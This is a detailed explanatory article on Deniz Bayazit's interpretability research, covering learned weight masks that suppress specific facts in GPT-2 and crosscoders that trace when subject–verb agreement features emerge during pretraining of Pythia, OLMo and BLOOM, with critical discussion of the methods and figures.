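# Deniz Bayazit's research on when features emerge in language model pretraining

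## Who is Deniz Bayazit, and what did her first study of stored knowledge find?

Deniz Bayazit is a doctoral researcher at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, who studies how language models work internally. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) looked for the weights a model needs to express particular facts. They presented the work in 2024 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. In her next study, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) examined when features arise during training rather than where models store knowledge.

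Bayazit earned her bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Brown University between 2016 and 2021. There she worked with Stefanie Tellex and Ellie Pavlick on robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. One project turned sentences that mention landmarks into flight plans for a drone, in outdoor places that were new to the system. In September 2021 she moved to Lausanne to work with Antoine Bosselut, and EPFL lists her as a doctoral assistant in its Natural Language Processing Lab. In her CV, she gives her interests as the mechanisms, behaviour and training dynamics of large language models. She has also worked on larger projects at EPFL, including the medical model Meditron-70B and a study of how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer assessment questions from 50 of the school's courses.

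### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The text passes through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the list of numbers that represents a token and produces a new list, called the layer's activation for that token. The layer multiplies by numbers called weights, which stay the same whatever the text is. GPT-2 small, the model Bayazit used most, has 117 million weights and 12 layers.

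The weights get their values in pretraining. A program runs a very large body of text through the model in batches, and after each batch it shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually came next. Developers often save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. A "4B" checkpoint is the model after four billion tokens.

Nobody enters facts into a language model's weights by hand, so it is not obvious which of GPT-2's 117 million weights matter when it completes "A cafe is a" with "restaurant". To find out, Bayazit's study uses perplexity and ablation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a single word, it is one divided by the probability the model gave to the correct word, so a model that gives "restaurant" a one-in-a-hundred chance has a perplexity of 100 on it. Ablation means removing part of the model,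 here by setting weights to zero, to see how the output changes.

### Learning what to cut

Bayazit hypothesized that any fact of this kind depends on a limited share of the weights, which can be removed without much harm to anything else. She and her co-authors call such a share a knowledge-critical subnetwork. They write a fact as a triplet, such as (cafe, IsA, restaurant), turn it into a sentence, drop the last word and compute the model's perplexity on that word. Removing the right weights should make the perplexity on "restaurant" far higher but leave "A casserole is a dish" and ordinary prose as probable as before.

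The facts came mostly from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. The team built seven small groups of related facts, each centered on a word such as "location" or "communication" and containing 11 to 19 facts. They used another 9,751 WordNet facts as controls during the search and held out 50 more for testing. For general language, they used WikiText-2, a standard collection of text.

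Testing every possible cut is infeasible with millions of weights, so Bayazit and colleagues used gradient training to learn which weights to cut. They froze GPT-2's own weights and gave each one a switch. Gradient training can't adjust a plain on-off switch, because a tiny change has no effect until the switch flips. The team therefore put a continuous number behind each switch, added random noise, squeezed the result into a score between 0 and 1, and rounded it at 0.5. The model runs with the rounded switches, while the training updates use the smooth scores.

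What the training minimises is a sum of four terms:

L = 1.5 × L(suppress) + L(control facts) + L(language) + λ × L(size)

The suppression term measures how far the cut model's predictions on the target facts are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. Minimising it makes "restaurant" less likely without training the model to give a particular wrong answer. The next two terms compare the cut model with the original, on the control facts and on general text, and they grow as the two models' predictions diverge. All three terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The last term is the average probability that a weight belongs to the cut, and minimising it keeps the cut small. Its multiplier λ starts at 2 and rises to 3 in the second half of training.

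Removing a fact from the model is easier than preserving the others. When the team dropped the control-facts term, perplexity rose by 21,141 on the target facts, but it also rose by 1,698 on the control facts. The search had broken the model's general ability to complete sentences of that form.

The switches covered only the main weight matrices in the upper half of the layers. Bayazit and colleagues had found that masking all the layers did more damage to the control facts, which fits earlier evidence that the lower layers handle basic linguistic work. The restriction was reasonable, but it meant that the method could not detect whether a fact also depended on the lower half.

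### What the cuts did

The table gives the change in GPT-2 small's perplexity after each kind of removal, averaged over the seven WordNet groups and three random seeds.

| Removed part | Maskable weights kept | Target facts (before: 162.4) | Control facts (before: 73.2) | General text (before: 37.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned cut, single weights | 98.6% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 98.6% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
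| Learned cut, whole neurons | 95.3% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 95.3% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The first two rows show the main result. Removing a selected 1.4% of the maskable weights damaged the target facts about 24 times as much as removing a random 1.4%, and it left the control facts intact. The selected set is "sparse" only as a share of the maskable weights, since it still contains several hundred thousand weights for a dozen or so facts.

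The average rise in perplexity, 590.9, somewhat overstates the method's effect. More than half of it comes from a single group, the facts around "magnitude", where perplexity rose by 2,217. For the "building" group, perplexity started at 52 and rose by 62. Perplexity also exaggerates large drops in probability. Measured in log-probability, the average fall was 1.1, so the right word kept roughly a third of its former probability. GPT-2 small was also never very good at these facts. Its original perplexity of 162 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6% for the right word. The cut therefore makes a weak association a good deal weaker but does not delete it.

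Removing whole neurons worked less well than removing individual weights. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and removing it removes all the weights attached to it. This strongly suppressed the target facts, but it also hurt the control facts more than removing random neurons did. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that each neuron is used for many unrelated facts, and that a single fact can therefore be isolated by selecting weights but not by selecting neurons.

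The weight masks also worked on larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion weights. Across three of the WordNet groups, the average rise was 256 for the medium model, 5,780 for the large one and 536 for the largest. With two seeds per group and such scattered results, these numbers don't establish a trend with size.

In a harder test, the team checked whether the knowledge stayed suppressed after further training. They used CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions built on ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. The team could match 363 of the 1,221 test questions to the facts behind them. They learned which part of GPT-2 small to remove to suppress those facts, removed it, and then fine-tuned the model on the benchmark in three ways.

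- When they trained only a new output part for choosing answers, accuracy on the 363 questions was 14.4 points below that of the uncut model. It ended at about 23%, where guessing gives 20%.
- With LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the model frozen, the loss was 4.0 points.
- With full fine-tuning, which lets every weight move, including the ones set to zero, the loss was 3.6 points.

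The first result is solid. The other two are differences of 13 or 14 questions out of 363, or about four percentage points, and sampling error on a set of that size is two or three points. Random cuts did less harm in all three cases, so the direction is at least consistent. But most of the deficit disappeared once the model had more freedom to adapt.

### What "critical" means

The paper's own results are the best evidence that the method, despite what its name suggests, does not find the place where a fact is stored. When Bayazit and colleagues ran the search three times for the same facts with different random seeds, the resulting cuts shared only 3–4% of their weights. Cuts for different groups of facts, made with the same seed, overlapped by about as much (3.56%), so one could not tell from the overlap alone whether two cuts were for the same facts.

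They then combined the three cuts for each group. Removing the weights common to all three raised perplexity on the targets by only 7.9. Removing every weight that was in any of them raised it by 1,984, compared with 379 for a single cut, but it also raised perplexity on the control facts by 44.9 instead of 0.7.

The simplest explanation is that a great many weights each contribute a little to "restaurant", and that a knowledge-critical subnetwork is one of many sets of weights whose removal is enough to suppress the fact. If the fact were stored in one small place, the searches should have kept finding the same weights. Several complete copies don't fit well either, because removing one would leave the others working. There was some regularity at a coarser scale, with the removed weights densest in the seventh and twelfth layers, especially in a few attention heads, the parts of a layer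 that carry information from one token to another.

The cuts were still not arbitrary. The team removed more weights at random to see whether the facts would come back, as they might if the search had found a fragile solution, and they did not.

The evidence that the cuts also work on other wordings is weaker. Bayazit and colleagues tested the cuts on 20 phrasings that the search had not used and concluded that the suppression carried over. Perplexity on the target facts rose by 492 to 916, depending on the group. But GPT-2 small's perplexity on these less natural phrasings averaged 3,231 before the cuts, so the rise was about 15 to 28%. With the original wording, perplexity on the same groups had at least doubled. Much of what the search found may be specific to that wording.

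### What has changed since

The 2024 study used old, small models (GPT-2 dates from 2019). In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) adapted its learned masks to four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each fact, they learned a separate mask for each question format, such as open question, multiple choice or fill-in-the-blank. In one representative test, on countries and their official languages, removing the components for one format cut accuracy in that format by 29 to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. They masked attention heads and neurons, the coarser unit that had failed on GPT-2, so the earlier failure may have been due to the small model or the way the search worked. The models recovered much of the lost accuracy when they were allowed to reason step by step before answering.

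Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether finding the weights that store knowledge helps to remove it. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, they planted facts about fictitious authors in a known 10% of the value vectors, a part of each layer where many researchers think facts are stored. They then ran four removal methods on that region and, for comparison, on a different region chosen at random. The balance between forgetting the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest was practically the same in both.

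Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more hopeful answer. They planted invented people's personal details in known weights and found that current removal methods barely target those weights. The best scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a simple method given the true location scored 0.915. When the researchers tried to recover the data with more training, the simple method also leaked the fewest email addresses, although the best ordinary method protected phone and licence numbers equally well.

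The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Lee and colleagues ran the same algorithms in both places, which makes their comparison cleaner, but they measured how well the model forgot the facts, not whether the facts could return. Boglioni and colleagues report an advantage mostly in preventing that return, but they compared their informed method with rivals that use different algorithms. Location may matter little for making a model stop giving an answer and more for preventing the answer from returning.

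In narrow cases, researchers can still precisely remove a behavior from a model after training. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) splits the weights of a 12-block model into components and removes the ones that complete "import numpy as" with "np". This has almost no effect on how the model handles other text.

In a larger change, some researchers now decide during pretraining where knowledge will be stored instead of searching for it afterwards. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and let articles labelled as biology update only a reserved set of weights, which they then set to zero. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after a standard removal method. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining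 Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive field its own removable module and tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With a module removed, the model performed much like one that had never trained on that field's texts. But the developer has to choose the fields before pretraining starts, whereas Bayazit's masks can be applied to a finished model and any list of facts.

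## How does the crosscoder method follow a feature through pretraining?

The masks in Bayazit's first study show what a finished model depends on, but not how that dependence developed. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) asked when language models acquire the features they use for subject–verb agreement, the rule that a verb's form matches its subject ("the farmer is", "the farmers are").

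A benchmark can show when a model learns subject-verb agreement. If the model picks the right verb half the time at one checkpoint and nine times out of ten at a later one, it learned something about agreement in between. A loss curve gives similar information. But the model's accuracy could be the same whether it chooses "are" after "the farmers" because it has learned the particular word "farmers" or because it has a general feature for plural subjects.

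Researchers often look inside a model with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs a layer's activation by combining a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations, and ideally it is active on something a person can name, such as plural nouns.

Features are hard to follow across separately trained autoencoders because each autoencoder learns its own dictionary. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) used six autoencoders, one for each checkpoint it studied of a Japanese-English model. Feature 9 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 9 in the next, and matching features by similarity is unreliable because two autoencoders can differ even when the model is the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed. In one test, with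 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. So if a feature has no match at the next checkpoint, the model may have lost it, or the second autoencoder may have divided up the activations differently.

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) reduces the problem with a series of autoencoders, each starting from the previous one. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained independent autoencoders at seven checkpoints, then paired features whose activations on the same text had a correlation of at least 0.5. Bayazit and her co-authors avoided the matching step by using a crosscoder.

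### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several sources at once, so that they share one dictionary. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2024 research note from the AI company Anthropic, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They tried it on the layers of one model and on Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning, and called the results preliminary. Bayazit and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a single pretraining run.

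They run the same text through every checkpoint and collect the activations. For each token, the crosscoder combines these into one list of feature activations, the shared code:

f = ReLU( Σ E(c) x(c) + b )

Here x(c) is the activation at checkpoint c, E(c) is a matrix of learned weights for that checkpoint, b is a learned offset, and the sum runs over the checkpoints. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, which switches a feature off. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the shared code:

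x̂(c) = D(c) f + d(c)

The decoder D(c) contains one vector per feature. The rebuilt activation is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by how active its feature is, plus an offset d(c). Training minimises this loss:

L = Σ ‖x(c) − x̂(c)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖Dᵢ(c)‖

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the checkpoints. The second is a penalty on every feature i at every checkpoint, equal to the feature's activation times the length of its decoder vector. The multiplier λ balances the two terms. The paper's formula omits λ, but its list of settings gives the value as 2. Because each checkpoint's vector adds to the penalty separately, training shrinks the vector at any checkpoint where the feature does little to reconstruct the activations. This can make a feature specific to one checkpoint, but it can also make a feature look that way when it isn't.

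The lengths of the vectors give the first score, the relative decoder norm, which Lindsey's team had already used:

RelDecᵢ = ‖Dᵢ(c2)‖ / ( ‖Dᵢ(c1)‖ + ‖Dᵢ(c2)‖ )

If a feature's vector has length 0.1 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.4 at the later one, its RelDec is 0.8. A value near 0 means the feature is mostly present at the earlier checkpoint, a value near 1 means it is mostly present at the later one, and 0.5 means it is equally present at both.

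The shared code solves the matching problem but limits how a feature can change. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that with a shared code alone, a feature is active on a token either at every checkpoint or at none. Its strength and direction can change, but it can't come to respond to more words. If a model's detector for "women" gradually widened into a detector for all plural nouns, this crosscoder would have to show one feature fading and another growing. He, Shen and colleagues use a variant that counts a feature as active at a checkpoint only if it also contributes enough there.

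### Choosing the checkpoints and training

Bayazit and colleagues used three open models, each with about a billion parameters and public checkpoints. Pythia has many checkpoints from early in training, OLMo was trained for much longer (about three trillion tokens), and BLOOM is multilingual.

They chose checkpoints by looking for large changes in accuracy on agreement tests and in the cosine similarity between different checkpoints' activations on the same sentences. Cosine similarity is 1 when the activations point in the same direction. They took the activations from the middle of each model, layer 8 of 16 in Pythia and OLMo and layer 12 of 24 in BLOOM. Earlier work had found more abstract linguistic information there, while the first and last layers are closer to the input and output words.

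- In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% at 128M tokens to over 90% at 4B, with a smaller bend at 1B, where the model already handled irregular plurals but not yet sentences with a distracting noun. The team chose 128M, 1B, 4B and the final checkpoint, 286B.
- OLMo improved at 2B, shifted again at 4B and settled around 33B. Its activations went on changing until the end of training, at 3,048B, and the team used all four checkpoints.
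- For BLOOM they chose 550M, 6B, 55B and 341B. Accuracy jumped at 6B, by different amounts in different languages, and levelled off after 55B.

The method can compare only the checkpoints the researchers give it. The three-way crosscoder for Pythia uses checkpoints at 1B, 4B and 286B tokens, so almost 99% of training lies between the last two. A feature that appears at 286B but not at 4B could have arisen anytime in between. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence their conclusions.

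The team trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features, and training used 400 million tokens sampled from the model's own training data or, for BLOOM, from a substitute with the same mix of languages. Training took about 6 hours for a pair and about 12 for a triplet on one A100 graphics processor. The dictionary size, λ, learning rate, batch size and initial decoder length match those in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which describes its main settings as defaults chosen by intuition and not systematically tuned.

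A crosscoder makes checkpoints comparable, but training it again with a different seed could still produce a partly different dictionary. Two findings make this less worrying for Bayazit's study, although both come from ordinary autoencoders rather than crosscoders. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between seeds for autoencoders with ReLU and this type of penalty than for a popular alternative. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the signal that matters for a model's predictions. Features selected for their effect on predictions are therefore probably among the more reproducible ones.

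### Measuring a feature's effect

A long decoder vector doesn't prove that the model uses the feature for agreement. The vector may point in a direction that has no bearing on the choice between "have" and "has". Bayazit and colleagues therefore measure each feature's indirect effect, or IE, on sentence beginnings with one right and one wrong next token. After "The octopi", for example, "have" is right and "has" is wrong. For Pythia and OLMo they took 3,577 such items from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. They scored each item by

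m = log p(wrong) − log p(right)

and defined the indirect effect as the change in this score when the feature's activation goes to zero:

IE = m(feature set to zero) − m(feature left alone)

Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 2% and "has" 1%. Then m is log(0.5), or −0.69. If removing a plural-noun feature brings both words to 1.5%, m rises to 0, and the feature's IE is 0.69. A positive IE means the feature was helping the model choose the right word, and a negative IE means it was pushing the model toward the wrong one.

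Removing 16,384 features one at a time, for every item and checkpoint, would be slow. The team instead estimated all the effects together with integrated gradients, following *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a paper that Mueller co-wrote. They scale the feature activations to 0%, 10% and so on up to 90% of their real values. At each of these ten levels they compute the gradient of m, which is how fast m changes with each feature's activation. The estimate is the average gradient times the full drop to zero:

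IE ≈ (0 − a) × average gradient

where a is the feature's original activation. The cost stays the same however many features there are. There is now a cheaper option: in *RelP* (2025), a different estimate did about as well as ten-step integrated gradients at finding agreement features in a much smaller Pythia model.

Bayazit and her co-authors warn that gradient methods don't strictly guarantee a causal relationship, although earlier work found strong correlations with exact interventions. According to the appendix, they set any average effect below 0.1 to zero, but the paper's plot for Pythia shows positive effects no larger than about 0.05, so the cut-off cannot have applied to every result.

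Another complication is that an IE depends on everything between the middle layer and the output. He and colleagues studied the last step of that path, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each token. In Pythia, this matrix reorganizes between training steps 512 and about 1,600, or from 1B to a little over 3B tokens at roughly two million tokens a step. That is close to the gap between Bayazit's 1B and 4B checkpoints. At step 512 of the larger Pythia-6.9B, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the final activations whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

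If a feature has a low IE at 1B and a high one at 4B, the feature itself may have grown, or the rest of the model may have become able to use it. The IE shows when a feature begins to affect the answer, which can be later than when the information first appears.

### Turning effects into shares

The paper's own contribution to the scoring is the relative indirect effect, or RelIE. It is each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect, ignoring signs:

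RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / ( |IE(c1)| + |IE(c2)| + |IE(c3)| )

A feature with absolute effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at three checkpoints has a RelIE of [0.1, 0.3, 0.6], so 60% of its total effect falls at the last checkpoint. For a pair of checkpoints, the team reports only the later one's share. If that share is below 0.3, they assign the feature to the earlier checkpoint, and if it is above 0.7, they assign it to the later one. Otherwise, they call the feature "shared".

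Dividing by the total removes information about the size of the effects. Effects of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.006 also give [0.1, 0.3, 0.6], though such a feature hardly matters. Starting with only the features that have the largest effects limits this problem, but a feature selected for its effect at one checkpoint can still have a weak effect at the others.

Losing the sign is a more serious problem. A feature with an IE of −0.1 at 1B and +0.1 at 4B gets a score of 0.5 and counts as shared, just like one that helped by 0.1 at both. Yet the first feature went from hurting the model's grammar to helping it, which is the kind of change the study was designed to find. Negative effects are common among the features the team examined. The axis of their Pythia plot runs from −0.20 to 0.05, so the strongest effects in it are harmful. That plot shows the sign of the five highest and five lowest effects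 at two checkpoints, but the tables of labelled features give only the shares.

### Labelling the features

The final step is to work out what the features respond to. For each checkpoint, Bayazit and colleagues took the ten features with the highest IE on the task and read the text on which each was most active. They described each feature and scored its consistency and complexity from 0 to 1. For BLOOM, they also listed the languages in which each feature was active. When none of them spoke a language natively, they used translators and had at least one native speaker check the result.

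The annotators labelled each feature without seeing its RelIE, a good precaution because someone who expects later features to be more abstract might otherwise describe them that way. The authors still note that labelling is partly subjective, that features from very early checkpoints are harder to interpret, and that some of a model's concepts may have no equivalent in human language. The complexity scores could have shown more directly whether features become more abstract, but the tables of Pythia and OLMo features list only the descriptions.

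### Checking the scores against real ablations

To test RelIE, the team directly ablated the ten features with the highest estimated effects on each of four BLiMP subtasks. They removed the features one at a time and measured how much the model's preference changed at each of two checkpoints. They then ranked the features by the ratio of the two changes and compared this ranking with the rankings from RelIE and RelDec. The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over the four subtasks. A correlation of 1 means that the order is identical.

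| Checkpoints compared | RelDec | RelIE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 128M and 1B | 0.710 | 0.957 |
| Pythia, 1B and 4B | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Pythia, 4B and 286B | 0.781 | 0.942 |
| OLMo, 2B and 4B | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| OLMo, 4B and 33B | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| OLMo, 33B and 3,048B | 0.797 | 0.932 |

The paper reports an overall average of 0.945 for RelIE and 0.787 for RelDec on Pythia, and 0.952 and 0.843 on OLMo. The OLMo averages don't match the paper's rows, which average 0.939 for RelIE and 0.888 for RelDec. Using the row averages reduces RelIE's lead on OLMo from 0.109 to 0.051.

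RelIE is still the better guide in most cases. It did better in all 12 Pythia comparisons and in 8 of the 12 for OLMo. The exception is OLMo between 4B and 33B, where RelDec did better on three of the four subtasks. With so few features in each ranking, a couple of them changing places could produce a difference of that size. RelIE's advantage is large in the comparisons with a final checkpoint, where RelDec falls below 0.8 for both models.

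Bayazit and colleagues conclude from this test that RelIE finds features that are both more interpretable and more relevant to the task. The test can't show that the features are more interpretable. RelIE is computed from an estimate of ablation's effects, and the test compares it with the measured effects, so the high correlation shows that the estimate is good. The correlation doesn't depend on the features' labels and would be just as high if every label were wrong. RelDec was also at a disadvantage, because it describes a feature's presence in general and the test measured effects on one task.

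### How much the crosscoder misses

These scores apply only to the part of the activation that the crosscoder can rebuild. To see how much information is lost, the team replaced the real middle-layer activation with the rebuilt one and measured the increase in the model's prediction loss. The table shows results for the three-way crosscoders, averaged over three seeds. A "dead" feature is one that was never active on the test text.

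| Crosscoder | Active features per token | Dead features | Added loss, first checkpoint | Added loss, second | Added loss, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (1B, 4B, 286B) | 215 | 19 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| OLMo (4B, 33B, 3,048B) | 225 | 101 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| BLOOM (6B, 55B, 341B) | 118 | 19 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The paper describes the added loss as mostly below 0.2, but around 0.35 when the checkpoints are far apart in training. Across all the pairs and triplets of checkpoints, 17 of the 27 values are below 0.2, and the highest is 0.54, at Pythia's final checkpoint. If the loss is measured in natural-log units, as is usual, an increase of 0.2 raises perplexity by about 22%, and an increase of 0.54 raises it by about 72%.

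The third checkpoint is not the main cause, since the pair of 4B and 286B already has an added loss of 0.48 at 286B. The paper's explanation is that less-trained models already have a high loss, so a poor reconstruction does them less damage. This is plausible, and it means that the low added loss at early checkpoints is weaker evidence of a good reconstruction than it looks.

At the final checkpoint, the crosscoder leaves out information that the model uses. Some of that information may concern agreement, and features missing from the dictionary can't appear among the top ten. A list of late features is therefore more likely to be incomplete for Pythia or OLMo than for BLOOM, where the added loss is 0.22 at the end of training.

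## What did the method find in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM?

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that language models start with features for particular words and word endings and later rely on features for broader grammatical categories. In BLOOM, they also see features for single languages merge into features that serve several languages. The features they labelled support this account best for the first few billion tokens of training. After that, the evidence is mixed for Pythia and weak for OLMo and BLOOM.

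### The models and the tests

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built the Pythia suite of models to study training (*Pythia*, 2023). Each model has 154 public checkpoints and was trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of English text. The Allen Institute for AI trained the version of OLMo that Bayazit used on 3.05 trillion tokens, also in English, according to its *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024). BigScience, an open collaboration, trained BLOOM on text in 46 natural languages (*BLOOM*, 2022).

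The agreement tests come from three benchmarks. Each test uses two sentences that differ in one word, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", and a model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability.

- BLiMP is in English. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, generated 67 sets of 1,000 pairs from templates. Six sets concern subject–verb agreement, and Bayazit's team used four of them. Two have plain plural subjects, regular or irregular, and two put a distracting noun before the verb, as in "The granddaughters of every customer".
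- MultiBLiMP covers 101 languages. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, made more than 128,000 pairs by altering real sentences, to test agreement in number, person and gender. Bayazit's team used English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi.
- CLAMS has matching tests in five languages, of which the team used English and French. It comes from Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, whose first author also co-wrote the crosscoder paper.

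The main comparisons are between 1B, 4B and 286B training tokens for Pythia; 4B, 33B and 3,048B for OLMo; and 6B, 55B and 341B for BLOOM. Pythia's accuracy on BLiMP rises from chance to above 90% by 4B tokens. Individual people scored 90.9% on the benchmark's agreement pairs, so Pythia was already near human accuracy after 1.4% of its training.

The results all concern one rule of grammar, in one layer of models with about a billion parameters. They are based on ten labelled features per checkpoint. Pythia's main comparison covers 24 different features, four of which the researchers could not interpret. With so few features, relabelling a few could change the findings.

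### Pythia

The table follows eight of Pythia's features. Each number is the checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect on agreement (its RelIE).

| What the feature responds to | 1B | 4B | 286B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
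| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Newlines | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

The "-ans" feature has over half of its effect at 1B and 15% at the final checkpoint. An ending like this helps with agreement because many words that have it are plural, such as "vans". But it doesn't help with "capitalists", for which Pythia has a separate feature. By 4B, the features with the largest effects include one for regular plural nouns in general and one for plural nouns that name people. The feature for nouns made from verbs has most of its effect at the final checkpoint.

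When Bayazit and colleagues released their preprint in September 2025, Bayazit (2025) described this pattern in a Bluesky thread summarising the results, writing that token-level detectors "drop out" of Pythia while higher-level grammatical features strengthen.

The "-ans" and "-ists" features do fade, but the feature for "man" doesn't follow this pattern. Its effect nearly disappears at 4B tokens, then returns to almost the same size at 286B as at 1B. The feature for "woman" also dips at 4B and recovers. Since RelIE ignores the sign of an effect, either feature could be helping at one checkpoint and hurting at another.

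The late features are also mixed. Of the nine specific to the 286B checkpoint, three respond to names, two respond to newlines, and one has no label. The other three respond to plural nouns in technical writing, nouns made from verbs, and prepositions.

Even some of these features aren't obviously useful for agreement. The feature for verb-derived nouns is active in both "my reactions tend" and "its performance degrades", so it can't by itself indicate whether the verb should be singular or plural. It might help the model recognise that a word is a noun and could be the subject. A preposition feature could help with "The granddaughters of every customer", where "of" is a clue that the next noun is not the subject. Both explanations are guesses, because the study measured how much each feature matters but not how it contributes.

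#### When the general features appear

The crosscoders trained on pairs of checkpoints cover an earlier stage. At 128M tokens, Pythia's labelled features include detectors for the endings "-ese" and "-ara". The comparison with 1B adds detectors for "man", "woman" and "-ists", as well as one for regular plural nouns, which has an effect only at 1B. A feature for nouns that follow a plural quantifier such as "most" or "many" appears at 4B. The first steps of this sequence are good evidence that features progress from word fragments to a general category, although many of the narrow detectors are still in use when the general one appears.

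The timing of later steps depends on the crosscoder used. Bayazit and colleagues give plural nouns for people as an example of the broader concepts that Pythia favors by 4B. In the three-way crosscoder, that feature has only 2% of its effect at 1B. But in the crosscoder for 1B and 4B alone, a feature for regular plural nouns that refer to groups of people has its entire effect at 1B. The two features come from separate dictionaries and may not be the same, but their descriptions are similar enough that the conflicting results don't support a firm date.

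#### After accuracy levels off

Pythia's features change between the 4B-token and 286B-token checkpoints, although its accuracy stays almost the same. Of the 100 features with the largest effects, many are important at both checkpoints, but many others have nearly all of their effect at only one. Bayazit and colleagues argue from this that the model's internal concepts keep changing after its performance has settled.

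But a new feature is not necessarily a new concept. Between 1B and 4B, a feature for plural nouns in HTML and code has all of its effect at 4B. Between 4B and 286B, a feature with nearly the same description has 98% of its effect at 286B. The model probably had some such detector at both 4B and 286B, and the crosscoder represented the earlier and later versions as different features. A crosscoder with one shared code has to do this if the set of words that activates a feature changes. Pythia's activations clearly keep changing late in training, but some features that seem to appear or disappear may be revisions of categories the model already had.

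### OLMo

OLMo was trained on ten times as much text as Pythia, so it should be a good test of whether features keep becoming more abstract. Bayazit and colleagues report that more abstract grammatical detectors emerge up to three trillion tokens, such as a feature for plural nouns that describe jobs or attributes. But their list of OLMo features suggests that this one emerged earlier. Its RelIE is [0.00, 0.50, 0.50] at 4B, 33B and 3,048B tokens, so after about 1% of training it was already as strong as at the end.

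The feature for nouns made from verbs is a more direct problem. It is one of the main examples of late abstraction in Pythia, but in OLMo a feature for such nouns has a RelIE of [1.00, 0.00, 0.00], which means all of its effect is at 4B, the earliest of the three checkpoints.

In OLMo, one detector for regular plural nouns is specific to the 4B checkpoint and another is specific to the 33B checkpoint. As with the code-related plurals in Pythia, it is hard to believe that the model lost this category and learned it again.

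Seven features are specific to the last checkpoint. Three detect newlines, one detects punctuation or conjunctions after names, and two have no interpretation. Only the seventh, which detects plural nouns for countable objects, fits the claim about grammar. The label "specific" is also loose, since one of the newline features has just 51% of its effect at the last checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that OLMo may keep surface-level detectors, such as those for newlines and suffixes, more than Pythia does.

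Newline features are unexpected here because each BLiMP test item is a single short sentence. Removing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so a feature whose removal has an effect must be active somewhere in those sentences, possibly at the beginning, where a line break would often come just before. The annotators' labels describe the text on which a feature is most active, which may differ from what activates it in the test. Some "newline" features may therefore do something more relevant to grammar than their name implies, but the published labels aren't enough to tell.

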